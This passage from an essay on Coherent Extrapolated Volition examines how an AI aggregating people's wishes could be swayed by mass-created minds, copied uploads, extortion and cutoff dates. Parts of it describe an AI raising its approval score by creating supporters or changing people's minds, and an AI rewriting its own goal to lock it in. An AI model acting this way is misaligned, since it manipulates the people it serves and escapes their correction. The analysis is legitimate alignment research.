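For ordinary people, a future worth nothing is slightly better than that. The 1 percent could therefore demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm, and everyone else would have reason to accept. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to start bargaining from such a lottery.

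Someone can gain this advantage without malice. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 existing people would choose option B if they won, and the other 900 would choose option A. Each of the 900 has a 90 percent chance of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of 0, for an average of 0.81. They would accept any deal that left them at least 900 units each. That could leave up to 190,000 units for the supporters of option B, enough to create 19,000 newcomers if they kept nothing for themselves. Equal division would have limited them to 10,000. The advantage is modest because option B gives the 900 a score of 0 rather than -100.

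In an Alignment Forum discussion of the same flaw, a commenter replied that such threats should stop working if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for anyone. If hell scored -1, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to ordinary people and the 1 percent could extract very little. But the AI would then be treating hell as only as bad as heaven is good. The critic also answered that a clever AI that wanted to hurt people would find something far worse than its victims could imagine, so some outcomes that sound unbearable might still be much worse than others.

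Other proposed repairs would affect new people in different ways:

- The AI could allow only deals that leave nobody worse off. The post on alignment targets objects that with billions of people, everything the AI might do, including nothing, makes things worse for someone.
- The AI could rule out any future containing a being who doesn't consent to being there. This would protect created victims, but a designer could make stone-watchers who gladly consented.
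- The AI could ignore any wish about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of it. This would block spite, but someone who supports option B may have no wishes about the existing people at all and just want their resources.
- Delegates could bargain without the lottery, but any solid majority could then do as it liked.

The post concludes that the problem lies in the very idea of an AI that does what a group wants. In its example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but billions of others want the AI to remove the liking. Everyone agrees about everything else, cares equally strongly and has no views about personal autonomy. An AI that served the group would alter Dave, whereas one that gave him a real say over its wishes about him would leave him alone. The post compares groups and their members to people and their cells.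 If a man wanted to upload his mind to a computer and let every cell in his body die, nobody would conclude that an AI serving him had misread him.

Dave's case shows that the two aims can conflict. A defender of CEV could reply that real people care about autonomy and might agree to protect each person from everyone else's wishes about them. But that protection would still depend on the group choosing it. It would also come too late for people created to be easily satisfied, because others would already have chosen what those people would want.

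### Whether people would converge or trade

The method of combining wishes would matter less if reflection led people to agree. Tomasik doubted that it would, pointing out that non-religious people who have thought equally carefully about abortion still disagree about whether it is wrong. There are also many ways to extrapolate a mind, and small differences between them could lead to very different results. One reply was that an AI could often prevent a conflict without settling the underlying disagreement, for instance by making most pregnancies wanted. This seems harder when one person's ideal future is full of stone-watchers and another's has none.

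In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to what people would want after much more reflection. Two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after 10 metres whichever way they walk, but even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart after 100 miles. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once an AI has supplied them, someone who values pleasure might want beings in an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any preferences, while someone who values satisfied preferences would want very different beings.

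People would have superintelligent advisers to help them think, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. Advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, yet people who started from different values, or trusted different ways of reflecting, could still reach very different conclusions. Past moral progress often depended on mistreated groups protesting and organising, but designers could make digital minds that never complain, and people who don't exist can't protest.

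Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial agreement followed by trade. Suppose each of the 100 supporters in the four-method example gives up something worth 7 of their 8 points, and it is worth as much to the people who receive it. Those 700 points would be enough to give each of the 600 opponents 1.1 points and each of the 300 indifferent people about 0.13. Everyone would then prefer the deal to creating nobody, so the AI would create the newcomers even if it required unanimity. The trade would fail if the opponents thought it wrong to create such people and refused to accept anything in exchange for allowing it.

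Tomasik later became more sympathetic to this kind of compromise. He still worried about what CEV might conclude, but wrote that cooperation means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

Trade also makes threats worthwhile, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that extortion could cancel or even reverse the gains. Beings who don't yet exist would be easy to use in such threats. Suppose someone threatened to create a crowd of miserable people, and 600 others each considered this 1 point worse than creating nobody. Together they would spend up to 600 points to prevent it, even if the person making the threat had no wish to carry it out. They would spend more if they cared more about new people.

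## Whose wishes count once new people exist

If an AI following CEV extrapolates people's wishes only once, people created afterward have no say in the result. If it later repeats the extrapolation with everyone alive at that point, the new people's wishes count too, so creating people becomes a way to change the result.

Suppose the 100 supporters have used their equal shares to create 10,000 newcomers, who now outnumber the original 1,000 people. The newcomers want more people like themselves, and would still want this on reflection. None of the original people has changed their mind. The AI then reconsiders whether to create easily satisfied people.

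| | Original 1,000 | All 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 100 (10 percent) | 10,100 (92 percent) |
| Against | 600 (60 percent) | 600 (about 5 percent) |
| Equal share of the budget | 1,000 units | about 91 units |

A proposal that most people once opposed now has nearly unanimous support. Equal division protected the original people best the first time, but now it does them great harm. If satisfaction falls in proportion to resources, an original person's satisfaction drops from 0.9 to 0.08 when their share falls from 1,000 units to 91. The newcomers need only 10 units each and can spend the rest on creating others, which would bring their number to about 91,000. Another equal division would then leave the original people at about 0.01. That is almost option B, although the AI never scored option B as the better outcome.

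This depends on the newcomers having opinions about other people. Someone who only wants a stone to stay where it is has no view on whether the AI should create more people like that. If all 10,000 newcomers abstained, the vote would still be 600 to 100 against. So the people who raise a satisfaction score most efficiently won't necessarily be useful as voters, though a designer could also give them wants about other people.

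### Whether the proposal repeats the count

The 2004 text starts from the people then alive but doesn't say that only they will ever count. Yudkowsky would let the majority decide whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round", after the AI has rewritten its own procedure. He also expected a gradual change to direct voting, once people's actual decisions were close to what they would want on reflection. New people would presumably vote too, unless somebody excluded them.

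In *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard favored a continuing interaction between the AI and humanity over a plan to compute a "final" collective volition in advance. Continuing interaction lets the AI respond when people change their minds, but the AI's earlier actions can also affect whom it hears from later.

Yudkowsky had not solved the similar circularity in predicted regret, which he called the order-of-evaluation problem, but he did distinguish a circular question from a repeated one. Asking which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser is circular, because the question already assumes a definition. You can instead ask which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the same question of a version of you who is wiser by that definition, and repeat until the answer stops changing.

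It is circular to define the people who count as those whom the people who count would choose. An AI could instead ask the original 1,000 people whom to admit, then ask the enlarged group, and so on. But the result can depend on who is asked first. The original 1,000 might admit nobody, which would end the process at once, while the group of 11,000 might keep admitting newcomers until the budget ran out. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, as long as each was a good place to live. In this example, though, the original people would care very much which result they got.

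### When creating supporters pays

Whether an AI would create people to change the count depends on whose approval raises its score. Suppose 60 percent of the original people approve of what the AI is doing. If it creates 10,000 newcomers who approve of everything it does, approval among the original people falls to 10 percent. The table gives the AI's average score over the following century.

| The score measures approval among | No newcomers | 10,000 newcomers |
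|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Whoever is alive at the time | 60 percent | about 92 percent |

If only the original people's approval counts, the AI gains nothing from the newcomers' enthusiasm and does better without them. It would have another reason not to create them if it expected a later count in which they could outvote the original people. An AI scored on the approval of whoever is alive has an incentive to create them, much like the simulated recommender that ended up with the visitors it could predict.

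The second AI doesn't need to create anyone if it can alter the people who already exist. Since 600 of the original 1,000 already approve, changing the minds of another 320 would also give it 92 percent approval. Counting only the wishes of a fixed list of people wouldn't prevent this unless the AI also used the wishes they had before it began to influence them.

### Why an AI might freeze the list

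An AI could also serve the people alive at each moment without trying to raise approval over time. This is the design Wei Dai examined in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*. It ranks complete histories of the world, w, by this measure:

U′(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to the people who exist when the AI decides

Suppose the AI is about to allow the creation of the 10,000 newcomers, and predicts that it will then divide the budget equally among everyone alive. Today it serves only the original people. Of these, the 900 who kept their shares are at 0.9, for a total of 810. After the new division they would be at 0.08, for a total of about 74. By the measure the AI uses today, its own future conduct would be a disaster for them. If it can rewrite itself, it can prevent this by adopting a different measure:

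U″(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to the people who existed at T₀

T₀ is the moment at which the AI rewrites itself. It does this because an AI that maximises a measure has reason to stop its future self from maximising a different one. It doesn't need to care about the original people for their own sake or think that later people matter less.

The original people benefit only because of the timing. If the AI first considered rewriting itself a day after the newcomers arrived, it would freeze a list of people whose wishes count on which the newcomers outnumbered the original people ten to one.

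U′ changes with the date and U″ does not, so the objection that only a badly programmed AI would confuse them is correct about the mathematics. But an AI that distinguished them would still have to decide how to compare today's U′ with next year's. If it uses only today's version, it has Wei Dai's reason to freeze the list. If it adds up the scores from every date, it can raise the total by filling later dates with people who are easy to please.

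Yudkowsky encountered the general problem before he proposed CEV. He wrote that a self-modifying AI with a constant utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function, so he looked for a goal that people could correct and that the AI would keep correctable when it rewrote itself. CEV is meant to be such a goal. The AI would freeze the list only if people wanted that on reflection, and they might prefer to give their descendants a say. Even if the list were frozen, the people on it could want later generations to make their own decisions. The commenter wedrifid pointed to such altruism and thought the frozen measure was at least coherent enough to put into practice without a catastrophic or absurd result.

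### Copies, digital voters and children

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* describes how someone could manipulate the count even if the AI takes it only once. In 2045, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that his rivals will start CEV in a week. He can't build his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as a computer file. If the AI gives every human equal weight, including uploaded ones, a trillion copies of Dr. Evil would leave everyone else with less than 1 percent of the total. He has room for only a few hundred separate uploads, but with compression, a trillion nearly identical files take up little more space than one. He gives each copy a unique experience in case the AI would count exact duplicates as one person.

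One commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself trillions of times to test different hypotheses, intending to merge the copies when one finds the answer. If everyone's wishes were counted before the merge, he would dominate the count by accident, so a rule against cheating would not cover him.

Counting all the copies as one person would solve the voting problem but could be unfair to them in other ways. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, torturing two identical copies is worse than torturing one, however we count their votes. A commenter on Wei Dai's story drew a more drastic conclusion, that any ethical theory that depends on counting people "appears doomed". There may be no natural way to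 count minds that can split and merge as easily as computer processes.

Fast reproduction can have the same effect without near-identical copies or a deadline. If a single digital mind doubled its numbers every month, its descendants would outnumber 8 billion people in 33 months. Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights. This could happen without anyone planning it. In their later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and electorates.

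Ordinary births can shift a count in the same way, but more slowly. Suppose a tenth of the population favours creating easily satisfied people, and couples in this group have three children while other couples have two. If everyone marries within their own group and all children keep their parents' views, supporters become a majority in six generations. Real children often disagree with their parents, which reduces this threat, but a designer could make digital minds that always keep the views they were given.

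Shulman and Bostrom compare designing a mind's preferences with bringing up a child. Parents and schools routinely use education, dialogue and admonishment to get children to respect existing institutions. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineering such attitudes into children's genes would be more controversial, even if it were safe and available to everyone, because some people object to that much control over what a child will be like. Under CEV, extrapolation may lead a child raised among supporters of option B to reject the family's view, because the child also has other wants and hears other opinions. But a mind built around that view may contain nothing that would lead it to a different one.

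Yudkowsky suggested that, for infants, humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it, just as we expect a six-year-old to become an adult before deciding what to be next. If stone-watchers had to develop a wider range of wants before their wishes counted, they would take more resources to satisfy and there would be fewer of them. But whoever defined maturity would have great influence over whose wishes counted later. Yudkowsky's selfish majority might make sure that everyone else grew up selfish too, and could describe this as helping them mature.

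### Closing the list

The simplest defence against Dr. Evil is to count only people who were alive on an earlier date, such as 1 January 2000. A commenter asked why groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000 should then have more weight than groups that didn't. Moving the date back to 1900 raises the same question about the century before.

Another commenter proposed ignoring deliberate population changes. Someone objected that nobody was planning to add a couple of million Carthaginians to replace those Rome wiped out. The commenter replied that Rome hadn't been trying to influence CEV, and that societies eventually stop holding such acts against anyone. The commenter compared this to a will. An heir who kills another heir after the will's author dies usually loses their share, but one who did so beforehand might keep it if the will made no exception. The comparison explains why we might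 treat Dr. Evil differently from ancient Rome, but it doesn't help us choose a fair cutoff date.

A cutoff date can be useful without being fair in that sense. Nobody can now add people to the population of 2000, so choosing that date would remove the incentive to create supporters. A future date would encourage people to create as many supporters as they could before it arrived. But a past date excludes everyone born after it. If the cutoff had been 2004, when Yudkowsky published his proposal, nobody now under 22 would be included. They would have to rely on older people caring about them, as would animals and digital minds.

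Yudkowsky started with the six billion people then alive because he thought they carried the "seed complexity" from which later values would grow, even though trillions or more might live in the future. He therefore thought some of the most important decisions were rightly theirs, although later generations could rethink them. He also imagined that the original six billion might impose a bill of rights on every later system forever, even if their descendants changed their minds. Such a bill would protect created people from a cruel majority in any later century, but it would also make any mistake in it permanent.

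Counting everyone who could exist would also stop numbers from mattering, because creating someone would add nobody to the list. Wei Dai saw some promise in the economist Robin Hanson's attempt to take account of past, future and merely possible people, but asked how to weight them. A commenter pointed out that equal weights would produce no result, because every possible set of preferences has an exact opposite.

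Counting only possible humans would avoid this, but the designer would then have to define a human mind. In the discussion of Dr. Evil, a commenter considered including every mind close enough to a typical one. Whoever chose the typical mind could choose the result. If the AI instead took the average of existing minds, Dr. Evil's copies would move the average towards him.

### Sharing votes, asking consent and limiting creation

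Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. This would make Dr. Evil's plan pointless, since a trillion copies would share one vote. If the rule covered all created people, the 100 supporters and their 10,000 newcomers would still have 100 votes out of 1,000, or about a hundredth of a vote each.

The newcomers might reasonably complain that they didn't choose how they came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom accept the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they originated. They and other defenders of vote-sharing can answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. In their 2023 propositions, Bostrom and Shulman say that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from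 making them.

The rule would be hard to accept if it applied to ordinary children. If parents passed on their votes, a couple with one child would leave that child two votes, while a couple with four would leave each child half a vote. If these family sizes continued for three generations, and people had children only with partners from families of the same size, a member of the small families would end up with 64 times as many votes as a member of the large ones. Society would therefore need one rule for copies and another for children, and it is unclear which should apply to a new digital mind that resembles nobody in particular.

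A different rule would count newcomers only if the people already counted agree. The 600 opponents could then keep the 10,000 out forever, even if the newcomers developed richer wants and came to resent their exclusion. Requiring consent doesn't reliably protect the original people either. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 want unlimited creation and the other 600 agree to admit 300 like-minded newcomers as a compromise. Supporters of unlimited creation now number 700 out of 1,300, a majority of 54 percent, and they can admit as many more people as they like. People as well informed as CEV assumes should foresee this, but real voters might not.

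Members could instead decide which new minds come into existence, and then count the wishes of every one that does. This avoids creating a permanent class without a say and gives members a reason to think carefully about whom they create. But it works only if somebody can prevent unauthorised creation, and few people would accept such control over human births.

Bostrom and Shulman think some control over digital births will be necessary. They argue that once we can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. In an earlier paper, they imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. They think we would probably set quotas, or require prospective parents to put up enough money to meet their children's needs.

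Enforcing such limits on digital minds would be intrusive, because society would need to know what was happening on every computer that could run one, including privately owned machines. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report whether it had found a crime and then discard its other memories. This would protect private information from other people, but everyone would still have to allow the search.

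They would also prefer new minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve protections for humans. This may be wise, but it resembles Dr. Evil's method because the authorities would be choosing their own electorate. Future generations would have trouble telling whether the protections survived because they were good or because someone had built the voters to like them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether engineering agreement this way is objectionable.

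### Animals and other sentient beings

The 2004 proposal leaves animals out of the group whose wishes the AI counts at the start. One argument for including every sentient being from the start is that leaving animals out is like counting only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. If only men counted, women would depend on how much men would care about them after reflection. Men might care enough, but few people would take that risk if the AI could simply count everyone. The risk seems greater for animals, because people already make enormous numbers of them suffer for slightly more enjoyable meals.

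An AI can count the wishes of every sentient being without counting those of beings it might create. If it tried to satisfy everyone it expected to exist after its decision, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with simple wishes, which is the problem Wei Dai originally raised. A more careful version counts the beings alive at each moment and adds new ones when they come into existence. The beings already counted decide whether to create new ones, knowing that the new beings will influence what happens next.

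Unlike a closed list, this version gives created beings a say, including victims. If 100 sadists created 10,000 victims, the next count would include 10,000 beings who wanted the suffering to stop. Letting new beings outvote the old can therefore save victims as well as empower stone-watchers. The victims would still suffer until the next count, unless the AI foresaw the result and refused to create them.

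The usual reply is that the AI doesn't need to consult animals directly. If animals' interests matter, people who knew more and thought for longer would realise this, and the AI would act on that concern or start consulting animals later. This reply is fairly strong if the AI adds up people's wishes. Suppose each of 1,000 people gains 0.01 from an industry that keeps 100,000 animals in misery. The AI would close the industry if each person valued the relief of one animal at more than 0.0000001, a hundred-thousandth of what they gain. As with the newcomers, the threshold is low partly because the AI counts each animal once for every person who cares about it.

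The way people treat animals now suggests that many don't care enough to protect them, or rarely think about the matter. Extrapolation should correct a lack of thought, but it might not correct indifference. In that case, only counting the animals' own wishes would protect them.

But it is hard to say what including animals would involve. Fred needed one fact to choose the right box, but a squirrel would need an entirely different mind to have an opinion about the future of the universe. Yudkowsky later warned on Arbital that animals' extrapolated wishes might be so unlike ours that people would dislike the result. Predators might want things we object to, although their prey's wishes would count too. Insects far outnumber humans, so if every animal had equal weight, the AI would mostly follow the extrapolated wishes of insects. Giving more weight to complex minds would prevent that, but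 a designer would have to choose the weights before anyone had reflected on them.

Yudkowsky generally preferred starting points that people could later change. If the AI counts only human wishes at first, humans can later decide to include animals, but if insects dominate the count from the start, humans might never regain control. This favours starting with humans, provided they would eventually be willing to share control.
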